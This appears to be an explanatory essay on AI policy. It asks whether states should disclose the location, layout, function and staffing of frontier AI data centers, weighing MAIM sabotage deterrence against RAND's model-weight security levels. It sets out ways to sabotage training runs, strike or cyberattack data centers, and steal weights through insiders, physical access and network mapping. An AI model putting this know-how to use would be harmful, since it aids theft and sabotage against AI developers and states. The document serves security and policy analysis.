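# Disclosing or concealing the location and layout of frontier AI sites

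## Why strikability and protection against theft make opposite demands

A frontier AI site is a data center, or a group of neighboring data centers, where a company or state trains and runs the most capable AI models of its time. Two bodies of advice conflict on how much a rival state should know about such sites. Some strategists hold that rivals are safer when each can disable the other's most advanced AI project, which requires each to be able to find it. But security practice against espionage limits what outsiders learn about a site's location, interior and staff. The conflict is sharp because the outsider that matters most to each is the same foreign government.

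### Destroying a project and copying its product

Frontier compute means the large clusters of AI chips that train and run the most capable models. These clusters are bulky and expensive, and they need a lot of power and cooling. Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and they encode its capabilities. They are stored as a file. In a study of how AI companies can protect their weights, the American research organization RAND (2024) put the size for frontier models in the terabytes.

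Anyone who wants to reproduce a model from scratch needs chips, training data and know-how. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who copies the weights skips training and everything it requires, but he still needs chips to run the model, which RAND estimated would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a fragment of a word). He also needs to know the model's architecture, its structure before training, which he may be able to infer from the weights. The figures are from 2024 and describe models that newer ones have long since surpassed, but making a model costs so much more than running a stolen one that a large gap would remain even if the figures were quite wrong.

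Destruction and theft therefore affect a rivalry differently. A strike on the chips sets the owner back but gains the attacker only time. A theft of the weights gives the thief a working copy of the model and leaves the owner's project intact, and the owner may not notice. An owner who keeps a second copy of the weights elsewhere can resume work after a strike once he finds other chips, while a thief gets one finished model without the means to train its successor. However, the chips and the weights are increasingly kept in the same building. The speaker in *Security*, a talk on the website of the research organization FAR.AI, noted that developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' laptops and expected the weights to move into the data centers.

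### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The case for keeping AI projects open to attack comes from Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a 2025 proposal by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. The name is modelled on the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction (MAD). Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) restate the reasoning in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. A state with sole control of superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, could develop new weapons faster than anyone else could answer them, and might undo nuclear deterrence. Its rivals could not rely on a promise to use the system peacefully, so they have a strong motive to sabotage the project before it succeeds. The danger sign that most worries Hendrycks and Khoja is an "intelligence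 recursion", in which AI research runs with full autonomy and each generation of systems builds the next. This could turn a lead of months into a decisive one. The hope is that no side will bid for dominance if every side expects such a bid to provoke sabotage.

The proposal arranges the sabotage as an escalation ladder. In the summary by the trade publication Data Center Dynamics, the ladder begins with espionage, followed by covert interference, in which insiders tamper with weights or training data and hackers quietly spoil a training run. The next step is open cyberattacks on a data center's cooling or on nearby power plants, and the last is physical strikes on the data centers. The three authors think physical strikes are probably unnecessary, but take them seriously enough to recommend building in remote places, where fewer bystanders would die. From here on, "strikable" describes a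 project that a rival could disable by cyber or physical attack.

Under MAD, the nuclear model for MAIM, a state that suffers an attack retaliates, and the fear of retaliation deters. Under MAIM, as Hendrycks and Khoja stress, the sabotage is preemptive. It removes the threatening project itself and can work without being traceable. MAIM therefore depends on a rival's current ability to reach the project. An owner who buries a data center, surrounds it with missile defenses or conceals it takes that ability away. Strategists call the first two measures hardening, and Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid any hardening that a rival could read as a drastic escalation. They want projects to stay "visible and vulnerable" to each other. There is a precedent in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted limits on their missile defenses,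 including where they could build them, because a shield over one country would have weakened the other's deterrent. An equivalent for AI would be a vulnerability agreement, in which rivals promise not to harden or hide their AI projects.

Critics doubt that the threat would work. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, point out that a state that halts its program out of fear loses about as much as one whose program a rival destroys, so it may as well carry on. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a determined racer would at least have to spend heavily on hardening, which slows its research and reveals its intentions. This reply has some force, but in making it they concede that part of MAIM's value lies in delay and warning. Another critic, David Abecassis, argues that a recursion could finish in days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say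 that most projections are for months to years. The timescale matters for disclosure because a state with only weeks to act would need to know about the rival's sites in advance.

### Five levels of protection against theft

For protection against theft, RAND defined five security levels for model weights, SL1 to SL5, each defined by the attackers that a system at that level can probably stop. SL1 stops amateurs. SL2 stops most professional hackers making opportunistic attempts with moderate effort, and SL3 stops criminal syndicates and disloyal employees. SL4 stops most standard operations by the leading cyber-capable institutions, which the top states can run more than a hundred times a year. SL5 is for the handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority. Each level adds to the requirements of the one below, and SL5 requires storing all weights not in active service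 on a completely isolated network, along with eight independent layers of security and protection equal to that of Top Secret material. RAND judged in mid-2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. It based this judgment on interviews with about thirty experts, who disagreed most about the upper levels. A few thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state operation.

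The scale measures only protection against theft. RAND explicitly excluded the protection of a model's integrity and availability, which are what a saboteur attacks. A data center could in principle meet every requirement of SL5 and still stand in an open field within missile range. Strikability and good security can therefore coexist at the top of the escalation ladder, but less easily lower down. A hacker needs much the same access to spoil a training run as to copy the weights, so an owner who isolates the network to prevent theft also hardens it against sabotage, whether or not they intend to.

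### The same rival as striker and thief

Deterrence of the MAIM kind requires that a rival state know enough about a site to disable it. The relevant rivals are those able both to carry out such an attack and to build superintelligence themselves, which in practice means primarily the United States and China with respect to each other. Those states can also mount the operations against which RAND defined SL5. An owner who discloses a site to a potential striker is therefore disclosing it to the most capable potential thief, because they are the same state. RAND's evidence for the scale of state hacking includes a statement by the FBI director implying that China has more than 175,000 hackers. The statement was testimony in support of a budget request, so the number deserves some caution, but a state with a tenth of that workforce would still be the adversary security teams fear most.

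The two bodies of advice conflict directly over security at AI laboratories. Hendrycks and Khoja observe that security at most of them is lax and leaves their information open to well-resourced states, and they count this among the reasons sabotage is feasible and deterrence can work. RAND treats the same lax security as the problem to solve.

Published criticism of MAIM mentions this difficulty but does not examine it in detail. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues mainly that rivals will fail to observe each other well enough, but it adds that the observation MAIM needs might also enable industrial espionage, and that only "a fine line" separates watching a rival's progress from stealing secrets to overtake it. That argument concerns spying, but it also applies to voluntary disclosure, because a fact is equally useful to a thief whether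 he stole it or was told it. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman describe a transparency-security trade-off in arms control generally, in which monitoring thorough enough to assure one side that the other complies may also expose the monitored side to harm.

### Four kinds of site information

An owner could separately disclose several facts about a site, including its location, layout (how its interior is arranged), function (what runs there) and staffing (who works there).

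A physical strike requires knowing the target's location. A thief working over a network has little use for that information, but a close-access operation, which is espionage carried out physically near or inside the target, starts with it. RAND's catalog of 38 ways to steal weights includes close-access methods such as planted devices, evasion of entry controls and armed break-ins.

Layout covers the rooms, networks, guarding, and power and cooling systems. RAND's measures for SL4 include treating details of the weight security system as sensitive, so a company aiming for that level has already decided not to publish much of its floor plan. Inspectors are also interested in layout. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks the designs of nuclear facilities, partly by visiting during construction, to make sure they contain no hidden rooms or piping. *Verifying International Agreements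 on AI* (2025) suggests similar checks to rule out hidden chip clusters in data centers.

Function is the hardest of the four to judge from outside. A building used to train a new frontier model may look like the one next to it used to serve customers, and the MAIM proposal calls for states to be able to tell them apart so that nobody attacks a consumer service by mistake. AI Frontiers gives the example of American analysts who see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is actually preparing a nationwide cloud service. An owner has a motive to reveal what its buildings do if that keeps the wrong one off a target list, but an equally good motive to stay silent about which one holds the best weights.

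A thief benefits from knowing who works at a site because staff can hand over weights and know things that no file contains. RAND's catalog includes bribery, extortion and placing a spy among job candidates. RAND's later *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) adds that the techniques that materially improve AI systems reside partly in human expertise, and that a brief conversation can convey some of them. A missile crew doesn't need a staff list, but an intelligence service planning covert sabotage through an insider does, so the striker's needs overlap with the thief's on the lower rungs of the ladder.

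An owner can also choose the form of disclosure. A declaration is a formal statement by one state to another, or to an inspectorate, of what sites it has and what they do. It can give an address and leave out the floor plan. Where inspectors visit, managed access rules let the host shroud or withhold whatever is unrelated to compliance. Much depends on these rules when a building holds more than one secret. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes keeping AI data centers out of sensitive military installations because inspections there carry a greater risk of leaks.

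### Cities, weapons and data centers

This problem did not arise in the same form for nuclear deterrence, because the things a state hides are different from the things it leaves exposed. Missile submarines stay hidden so that they can survive a first attack and retaliate. The cities their missiles threaten cannot be hidden, so deterrence did not require anyone to declare the position of Moscow or Washington.

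In this comparison, a data center resembles the city. It is the target, and the means of attacking it (missiles, agents, undisclosed software flaws) are the attacker's secrets. It also has some of the city's visibility. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* describes such facilities as costly to conceal and often physically vulnerable, and Hendrycks and Khoja consider them too large and too hot to put underground easily. If so, an owner gives up rather little by disclosing a location.

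The comparison between data centers and cities does not extend to their interiors. A bomber crew does not need to know the inside of a city. Unlike a city, a data center contains a single file whose theft would give the site's strength to an enemy. A city is also recognizable from the air, whereas a data center's function may not be. The nuclear precedent therefore supports openness about location much better than openness about layout, function or staff.

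### The absence of any agreement

No vulnerability agreement exists. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the two countries agreed in September 2026 to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with a meeting due by November. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, the American treasury secretary then said that the two presidents had agreed in November that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included this commitment. In neither step did the two countries promise to leave data centers open to attack.

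Strategists also disagree about whether such a promise would be wise. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also start from the Cold War but reach nearly the opposite policy. They propose deterring conflict over artificial general intelligence by making the AI ecosystem more resilient, so that an attack would achieve less. A state that followed this strategy would have little reason to help a rival find its sites. Hendrycks and Khoja say that the more minimal forms of MAIM need no new treaty, which leaves each government to learn what it can through its own intelligence services.

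## What a rival must know to be able to disable an AI project

The intelligence a government needs to disable a rival's AI project depends on the kind of attack, because a recruited insider, a hacker and a missile crew need different facts. It also depends on what counts as disabling. No attack is likely to end a rich country's AI program for good, so the realistic aim is delay. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney's review of the debate over MAIM, counts attacks as effective if they set American AI development back by at least six months. The number is arbitrary, but some threshold is necessary because almost any attack causes a little delay.

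### Covert sabotage

At the bottom of the escalation ladder, insiders or hackers covertly spoil a training run. They need to know who has access to the training data and code, who among those people might cooperate, and which systems hold the run, but the site's address is of little use to them. They also need to know how the developer checks its own work. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by David Abecassis for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that developers track a model's performance meticulously during training. They may therefore notice interference long before the run ends, and they can then restart or go back to the last good version. A saboteur who doesn't know what the developer measures, or how often it saves a version, can't tell whether the sabotage will delay the project by months or by an afternoon.

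Staffing, function and network layout thus matter most for covert sabotage. The exception on Delaney's list of possible attacks is deniable physical damage to a site's cables or grid connections, which requires knowing the site's address. He also mentions that a state could falsely claim to have planted hidden flaws in a rival's model, which might make the rival hesitate to trust the model with military tasks. This would require even less knowledge than tampering, but the bluff would probably still need some detail that only a person with access could know.

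All of this works only while security is fairly weak. Barnett and Scher (2025) write in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that a regime of mutual sabotage needs security strong enough to keep the models from terrorists and other non-state actors, but weak enough for states to see each other's progress and interfere with it. On RAND's scale, this would put a project at about SL3, secure against criminals but not against the leading states. Delaney concludes that anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race for superintelligence should not want data centers to reach SL5, because states with workable cyberattacks are less likely to resort to missiles.

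It is unclear how long such a window could stay open. Barnett and Scher ask whether sabotage can be repeated, since each side will strengthen its defenses and each method may work only once. If they are right to worry, a rival must have detailed knowledge of people and systems and constantly update it.

### Open cyberattacks

An attacker who no longer cares about staying hidden can target the equipment that keeps the chips running, such as a data center's cooling or a nearby power plant. They need to know which control systems the site uses, who supplies its electricity and how fast the operators can switch to backups. The site's address is useful mainly for finding this information.

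Such attacks have had modest results so far. The best-known case is Stuxnet, a computer worm that destroyed uranium centrifuges in Iran. According to MIRI, it probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have. AI chips may be even harder to attack this way, because they can be of different makes and run by several organizations. Operators who notice the attack can also turn off the power. Abecassis therefore expects a slowdown at most. The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) observe in *Against racing to AGI* that very damaging cyberattacks have been rare, even in wars that involved leading cyber powers. They add that a future AI project could use large numbers of AI systems to find and fix its own bugs. Attackers will have AI systems too, so the past may be a poor guide, but at present a state would be unwise to count on stopping a large project by cyberattack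 alone.

### Physical strikes and the power supply

To carry out a physical strike, an attacker needs to know the site's location and that the building is the right one, but has little use for a floor plan or a staff list.

*AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) cites press reports that Iran deliberately targeted two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates on March 1, 2026. Debris from a downed drone damaged another in Bahrain, and the damage caused regional outages. Iran later threatened to destroy the $30 billion Stargate data center in the Emirates but did not do so. These wartime attacks are good evidence that a state can hit large data centers with cheap long-range drones when it knows where they are. They are weak evidence for MAIM, because stopping a particular AI project requires finding the building that matters to it, whereas a state that only wants to hurt an American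 company can choose any of its buildings.

The attacker can also aim at the power and cooling supply. Clancy and Naugle count electricity and water, along with chips, data sets and skilled workers, among the resources that each competing state tries to increase for itself and can try to reduce for its rival. Judging by their figures, the supply is also harder to hide than the halls. A rack of AI servers draws 30 to 100 kilowatts, and in some cases as much as 250. Ten thousand racks at 100 kilowatts would draw a gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. An owner might pass off the halls as warehouses, but could not disguise the transmission lines, substation and cooling equipment, which satellites can photograph.

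However, an attack on the power supply leaves the chips and the weights intact, so the delay lasts only as long as the repairs. In Clancy and Naugle's model, every input has its own lag between a shortage and the arrival of new capacity. An attacker would gain most by hitting whatever takes longest to replace, which may well not be the power line. An attack on a shared grid also harms people who have nothing to do with AI, and it may not stop a site that has its own generators.

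A site's electricity use can also reveal its function. Clancy and Naugle describe training as long, intense computation with a fairly predictable power draw, whereas serving users produces a more variable load. A rival with access to a site's load data might be able to tell the two apart. This may be getting harder, because Clancy and Naugle also report that the newest AI agents, which carry out long tasks for their users, need almost as much computing density as training does.

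The most severe attack on Delaney's list, a nuclear detonation high in the atmosphere, requires hardly any information about sites. It would wreck electronics across much of the continental United States, including AI data centers. Delaney considers such an attack much less likely than cyberattacks. Still, a state that knows little about its rival's sites may choose a less precise weapon rather than give up.

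### The chain from locating a site to disabling it

The requirements for disabling a project at a particular site can be put into one formula:

*chance of disabling = chance of locating × chance of identifying the right site × chance of reaching it × chance of doing enough damage*

Each term is conditional on success in the ones before it. Locating means finding the rival's sites, and identifying means determining which one runs the project. Reaching means getting a weapon, an agent or malicious code past the defenses. Enough damage means a delay longer than the attacker's threshold, such as Delaney's six months.

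Because the terms multiply, the overall chance of success can be low even when each step is likely to succeed. An attacker with an 80 percent chance at each of four steps succeeds only 41 percent of the time. Delaney does a similar calculation for the politics of MAIM. He gives a 70 percent chance that China will expect superintelligence in American hands to disempower it, a 60 percent chance that it will then attack, and a 60 percent chance that the United States will then back down. The product is about 25 percent. These are personal estimates, and Delaney notes that China's willingness to attack depends partly on how it expects the United States to respond, so his premises are not fully independent.

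The terms of the site formula also affect one another. Disclosing a site makes it easier to locate and identify, but the owner may then defend it more heavily because the rival knows about it, which would lower the rival's chances of reaching and damaging it. Disclosure makes a project more vulnerable to a strike only if the owner doesn't compensate by hardening the site, so a vulnerability agreement would have to cover both disclosure and hardening.

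### Eight sites and three strikes

In a hypothetical example, a state has eight large AI sites, and its rival knows the address of each. One of them runs the decisive project, which the rival wants to stop. The rival can strike any three sites. To isolate the value of knowing a site's function, assume that every strike reaches and destroys its target, so that three of the four terms equal 1.

If the rival can strike only three of the eight sites and can't tell them apart, it has to pick at random and has a 37.5 percent chance of hitting the right one. If the sites carry reliable labels, the chance is 100 percent. Without labels, the rival would have to strike all eight sites to be equally certain, so the labels help it as much as five additional strikes would.

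Labels help a rival even more when strikes can fail. If each strike has an independent 50 percent chance of success, a rival without labels succeeds 18.75 percent of the time (3/8 × 1/2). A rival with labels can aim all three strikes at the same site and succeeds 87.5 percent of the time. Partial knowledge also helps. If the rival can rule out four sites because they only serve customers, its chance in the original example doubles to 3/4.

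What each site does may therefore be harder for a rival to learn than where it is. If the rival already has the addresses, the owner's disclosing them does not improve its chances of disabling the project, but learning which site matters nearly triples them in this example. This assumes that the decisive project is at one of the eight known sites. If there is a 20 percent chance that it is at an undeclared ninth, a rival that knows exactly what the other eight do still has only an 80 percent chance.

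Information about what a data center is used for also goes out of date faster than information about where it is. A data center stays in place for many years, but its owner can move a training run to another site. Under a vulnerability agreement, a state could declare its locations once and then report new construction. If it also had to declare what each site was used for, it would have to update that declaration every time it moved the project.

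### Spreading the project and copying the weights

If the project in the example runs at more than one site, the result depends largely on whether it can survive losing one. The table shows the chance that three successful strikes on eight known sites would stop the project.

| How the project uses its sites | Sites unlabeled | Sites labeled |
|---|---|---|
| Runs at one site | 38% | 100% |
| Runs at two sites and needs both | 64% | 100% |
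| Runs at two sites and can continue at either | 11% | 100% |
| Runs at four sites and needs all of them | 93% | 100% |
| Runs at four sites and can continue at any one | 0% | 0% |

Spreading a project over several sites protects it only if it can carry on after losing some of them. If it can carry on at any one of four sites, three strikes can't stop it, even when the rival knows exactly where to aim. But if the project stalls whenever one site drops out, spreading makes it easier to disable, because a rival striking blindly is more likely to hit a site it needs. Real projects probably fall between these cases and would slow down as they lost sites. A rival would therefore need to know how the sites depend on each other as well as what each one does.

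This is mostly a future problem. Delaney mentions distributed training and underground data centers as ways for the United States to keep developing AI under attack, but notes that compute is currently very centralized and relatively easy to sabotage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect that progress in algorithms, hardware and distributed computing will eventually make it possible to advance beyond today's frontier without big data centers. If so, a regime that relies on striking those centers can only be temporary.

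Surviving copies of the weights lower the last term of the formula, the chance of doing enough damage, because the owner can load a copy onto the chips at the remaining sites and continue from there. Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* lists moving training to other facilities among its reasons to doubt that attacks would succeed. If the copy and the spare chips reduce the chance of a six-month delay from, say, 90 percent to 30 percent, the overall chance in the single-site example falls from 90 to 30 percent with labels and from 34 to 11 percent without them. To restore its chances, the rival would have to destroy the spare chips or the copies. To destroy the copies, it would need to know where the owner keeps them, which no owner worried about theft would want to reveal.

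Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy is in effect a plan to lower this last term. Simulations also provide a little evidence. In MIRI's essay on the tabletop exercises *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, Abecassis reports that the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's projects. Both sides slowed down but continued. He had not seen a game in which espionage, cyberwarfare or even physical strikes halted AI development, though he calls the sample limited. Players also decide in advance how effective sabotage is, so the exercises may mostly reflect their assumptions.

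### The difficulty of observing progress

The formula assumes that the rival knows a decisive project exists and when to stop it. Jason Ross Arnold disputes this in his essay for AI Frontiers, arguing that states can fail in two ways. A state can see a threat where there is none and attack needlessly, or it can miss a real project, in which case its own rival gets superintelligence first.

Arnold gives several reasons to expect such errors. One is that states would mainly watch compute, chips and data centers, which may be poor measures of progress. New algorithms, new architectures and more efficient use of data could matter as much, but watching for new buildings would not reveal them. His example is DeepSeek-R1, a model that a Chinese company released in January 2025 and developed for considerably less than American companies spent on theirs. He cites a report in The Cipher Brief that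 senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. A complete list of Chinese data centers would presumably not have warned them.

Another reason is that a breakthrough might come so fast that a rival has no time to understand it, let alone respond. Barnett and Scher write that states must be able to detect and answer dangerous development within the "breakout time", the time a country needs to advance in secret beyond the permitted level. They add that large training runs may be relatively easy to sabotage, while a small amount of further training on an existing model could give hardly any warning. In that case, the decisive project might not have its own site.

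Arnold also expects development to be decentralized. He counts at least a dozen laboratories working on frontier models in the United States alone, some with many worksites. He thinks China can observe American projects more easily than the United States can observe Chinese ones, because American laboratories have been lax about security and China's authoritarian system gives it more means of counterintelligence. The United States gets some help from Chinese companies that release their models openly. If this is right, the United States would probably learn more than China from equal disclosure.

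Arnold warns that uncertainty pushes both sides toward attacking early. A state that suspects its rival is close to superintelligence can strike at once or wait for better information, but waiting may be fatal if the suspicion is correct. The rival can work this out too, and may attack first. Each side also has a reason to spread false information that understates its progress, so reassuring news would be hard to believe.

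In reply to Arnold, Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility and sudden advances make conflict more likely. They deny that this counts against MAIM in particular, because any race to superintelligence would have the same problem, and without cooperation it would plausibly drive states to early or miscalculated escalation. They argue that MAIM at least proposes remedies, including verifying where chips are and using AI to help inspect data centers. They think states won't adopt such measures without a strong reason, and that the threat of sabotage would provide one.

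MIRI's essay had already objected that this is circular. A state can't credibly threaten to punish activity it can't see, yet the threat is supposed to produce the transparency that would let it see. Abecassis thinks the state would have to threaten something else, such as assets unrelated to dangerous AI, which others would regard as blackmail. The objection is weaker if states can already see a good deal through spying, and Hendrycks and Khoja do describe a deterrence that begins with each nation's own capabilities and later develops into verification. An unsigned comment under Wildeford and Delaney's article defends MAIM in a similar way. The writer agrees that limited visibility makes MAIM less stable than nuclear deterrence, but doesn't see a problem while security is terrible and there are few frontier data centers. The writer says states will eventually have to address it, for example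 by agreeing to centralize their compute and disclose how much they have, where it is and what it is doing.

MAIM didn't create the observation problem, as its defenders point out, but it makes the problem more dangerous than a policy of restraint would, because a state that has prepared to attack on suspicion can act on a false alarm at once. It isn't clear whether the threat of attack prevents enough dangerous projects to make up for this. Disclosing sites could help rivals learn what a given building is for, which is part of Arnold's problem, but it would do little to reveal a new algorithm.

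### Strikes on the wrong site

In the eight-site example, a rival that does not know which site hosts the decisive project and uses all three strikes will hit at least two unrelated sites. In five cases out of eight, all three targets will be wrong, and the rival will have started a conflict with a nuclear power without stopping the project. The owner may also interpret an attack on ordinary commercial data centers as the start of a general war.

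Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe how concealment could lead to such a mistake. In their scenario, one state starts hiding its most advanced AI work to protect it. Its opponent wrongly concludes that a particular data center is training the most advanced system so far and considers firing missiles at it to uphold deterrence, which risks nuclear escalation.

They argue that if frontier projects become very resistant to cyberattack and covert sabotage, the only threat left to a rival is a missile attack, a situation they call "dangerously unstable". This could happen even if the milder methods stopped working for only some of the relevant states, or still worked but did too little damage. Better security against theft could have this effect. A wrong identification would also do the most harm with the methods that remained, because a missile strike can't be undone, whereas a hacker who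 gets into the wrong network can withdraw.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that deterrence and a race to artificial general intelligence both increase the risk of nuclear escalation. They can't determine which is worse, and they do not conclude that states should reject deterrence. Wildeford and Delaney sketch the opposite policy, in which the United States hardens its projects, threatens massive retaliation and deliberately makes it hard for an enemy to judge where and how to strike. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without strong coordination about what would provoke an attack. The policy relies on the enemy being too unsure to attack. A desperate enemy might attack anyway, and would then be more likely to hit the wrong target.

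An owner who fears mistaken strikes has a reason to identify the sites that only serve customers. But doing so can also reveal which site to strike. For example, if a rival knows where all eight of the owner's sites are, labeling seven as harmless points it to the eighth. The rival would still have to decide whether to believe the labels.

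## What a thief gains from knowing a site's location, layout and staff

Published standards for AI security give little support to the assumption that keeping a site's location secret protects it against theft. The conflict between strikability and security rests partly on that assumption. Most of the physical measures in these standards control who can enter a building and what they can take out of it, and hardly any hide the building. Secrecy about a site's interior and staff is better supported, and it matters more once a thief can no longer get in over the network.

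### What the security standards keep secret

In the summary tables of its study of model weights, RAND (2024) lists physical measures for each security level, all of which work just as well if the site's address is public. At SL2, guards admit only authorized people to a data center, and the company restricts and logs visits. At SL3, guards or locks protect the building at all times, and staff regularly search it for intruders and unauthorized devices. SL4 adds more guards, a careful log of everyone who enters and a ban on devices near the machines that store the weights. At SL5, everyone inside is supervised, staff inspect equipment rigorously, and the company disables most means of communication in the hardware.

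The SL4 measure of treating details of the weight security system as sensitive is the closest measure in these tables to site secrecy. A company could follow it fully and still publicly identify the site as its own.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is newer and more detailed. It is the first draft of a standard from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that brings together security engineers from AI companies, government specialists and data center operators. The group wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of a thousand experts, several years and up to a billion dollars for a single operation.

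Thiergart and colleagues draw on ICD 705, the American government's rules for rooms in which officials handle the most sensitive intelligence, for their draft's building requirements. Every machine and workstation with a network path to the protected models has to stand in a "Red Zone", an enclosure with no gaps in its walls, floor or ceiling. It can have windows only where safety codes require them. The walls muffle sound and block radio signals, and equipment conditions the power supply so that nobody can read information off the power line. People enter through a pair of interlocking doors that admit one person at a time. Thiergart and colleagues mention location only to say that layered defenses, such as fences and controlled areas, should inform the choice of site and the layout of the building, and they don't tell companies to hide the address.

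This omission suggests that the task force did not think concealment important. The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, and concealing a large data center would surely be one of them, because a company would have to start before it bought the land or applied for a power connection. The omission is not conclusive, though, because the task force intends to add many other measures.

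General security standards go slightly further. ISO/IEC 27002, an international catalog of security measures, advises making buildings unobtrusive, with little outward sign of their purpose. NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalog, which Thiergart and colleagues adapt for AI, has an entry on facility location, but it covers hazards such as floods and earthquakes. A separate entry on operations security covers denying adversaries pieces of unclassified information that together reveal something sensitive, which could include an address. An unmarked building probably deters vandals and opportunists but is unlikely to hinder an intelligence service with satellites.

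Standards pay more attention to what outsiders can learn about and from the staff. RAND's 2026 study of algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems, defines five levels of protection that parallel SL1 to SL5. At the second level, the company trains employees in operations security. At the third, it prevents surveillance through windows and gives sensitive projects code names. At the fourth, it reviews publications and media appearances, sets social media policies and strict rules for foreign travel, and requires employees to report relationships. At the fifth, nobody works on the most sensitive insights remotely, and the company provides on-site living quarters, which would, if anything, make the site easier to recognize.

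Some experts with a background in ordinary cybersecurity doubted that advanced physical measures, such as soundproofing and shielded rooms, were necessary or worth the cost. Most experts from the intelligence community considered them essential for defending against states. The intelligence veterans have presumably seen more of the relevant attacks, many of which never become public, but people also tend to overrate the threats they spent their careers on.

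### Sorting the ways to steal weights

The table counts how many of the 38 ways to steal weights in RAND's catalog require a thief to know the site's location, layout or staffing, how many become noticeably easier with that knowledge, and how many are hardly affected by it. The counts give a rough idea of how useful each kind of information is to a thief. RAND did not sort its methods this way. This is a personal classification, and another reader might well move several entries. Layout includes the site's networks and equipment as well as its rooms and guards, and staffing includes outside contractors.

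| Kind of information | Necessary | Helpful | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 6 methods | 4 methods | 28 methods |
| Layout | 2 methods | 23 methods | 13 methods |
| Staffing | 4 methods | 10 methods | 24 methods |

A thief needs to know the location for six methods, all of which involve going there: entering the building to reach the machines, leaving infected devices for staff to pick up, getting past the locks and cameras, breaking open protected hardware, breaking in with weapons, and taking over the site by military force. Knowing the location also helps with reaching an isolated network, picking up signals that machines give off, eavesdropping, and tampering with the equipment a site uses. The remaining 28 methods, including nearly everything people usually call hacking, work the same wherever the building is.

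Knowing the layout is necessary for only two methods, getting past entry controls and breaking open protected hardware, because the thief has to know which locks, cameras or security chips the site uses. But it is helpful for 23, far more than knowing the location or staffing, mainly because layout includes the networks. RAND explains that a hacker can either use a flaw in a very common program, which works against almost anyone, or find out what software the target runs and look for a flaw in that. Flaws in common programs are much more valuable and harder to find, and a thief who has a diagram of the network can manage without one.

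A thief must know who works at or for a site to bribe or extort them, get at employees' devices away from work, or go through an outside firm that has access. Knowing this also helps with ten other methods, from sending deceptive emails to placing a spy among job applicants. It helps only a little with placing a spy. RAND notes that many organizations select candidates by similar criteria, so a state can train agents long before it chooses a target.

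A count of attack methods doesn't measure risk, because a thief needs only one way in and a real operation usually combines several. The experts RAND consulted largely agreed on how feasible the digital attacks are, but disagreed widely about physical access, suppliers and human spying, where site information matters most. One of the few relevant statistics is that almost 12 percent of more than 20,000 data breaches that American government bodies have made public involved a physical element. Many of these were probably ordinary crimes or lost laptops, so the share among operations by intelligence services could be quite different.

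The country a site is in matters separately from its address. RAND's analysis mostly assumes a foreign state that has to steal in secret, but it warns that weights are significantly harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power against targets on their own soil. On the day of the 2021 coup in Myanmar, soldiers broke into data centers across the country and held employees at gunpoint if they resisted. A company that builds abroad can't protect itself from the host government by hiding the address, because that government will have issued the permits, so the company has to choose the country carefully.

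### What an intruder needs beyond the address

In 2017 an employee of Heathrow Airport dropped an unencrypted memory stick in the street. According to RAND, it contained confidential details of security patrols, the positions of surveillance cameras and plans for protecting the Queen. Although Heathrow's location is public, the loss mattered because an intruder could have used the stick's contents to avoid the guards and cameras.

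The delivery of the Stuxnet worm shows how much work can remain after an attacker has found the site. The location of its target, the Iranian enrichment plant at Natanz, had been public for years, but the attackers still needed somebody to carry the worm inside. RAND cites a 2019 Yahoo News report that they set up several front companies to get a single mechanic into the plant and attacked five of the plant's suppliers beforehand. The mechanic allegedly plugged a USB device into either the control systems or an engineer's computer.

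If the report is right, most of the effort went into learning the plant's layout and staffing. The attackers had to find out which outside firms served the plant, whom the guards would let in and which machines were worth infecting. Physical access then let them into systems that they could not reach directly from the internet. Stuxnet was sabotage, but a thief would need the same kinds of information to get in, and he would also have to get something out.

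Some thefts require only that the attacker be nearby. Electronic equipment gives off radio waves, sound and other signals that can reveal what it is processing. RAND describes how the CIA studied the emissions of an Egyptian cipher machine and then picked them up with microphones in an office below the Egyptian embassy. An embassy's address is public, so the useful knowledge was the type of machine and its rough location in the building. Many experts think a frontier model's weights are too large to leak out this way. But the key that decrypts the weights is tiny by comparison, and a thief who captures it may need only to copy the encrypted file.

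Knowing about low-paid staff can be as useful to a thief as knowing about engineers. At the London office of Sumitomo Mitsui, a Japanese bank, attackers posed as overnight janitors and installed devices that recorded what employees typed, to try to steal hundreds of millions of pounds. RAND points out that attackers can use any service whose workers can enter a room with sensitive machines, even if the service has nothing to do with those machines.

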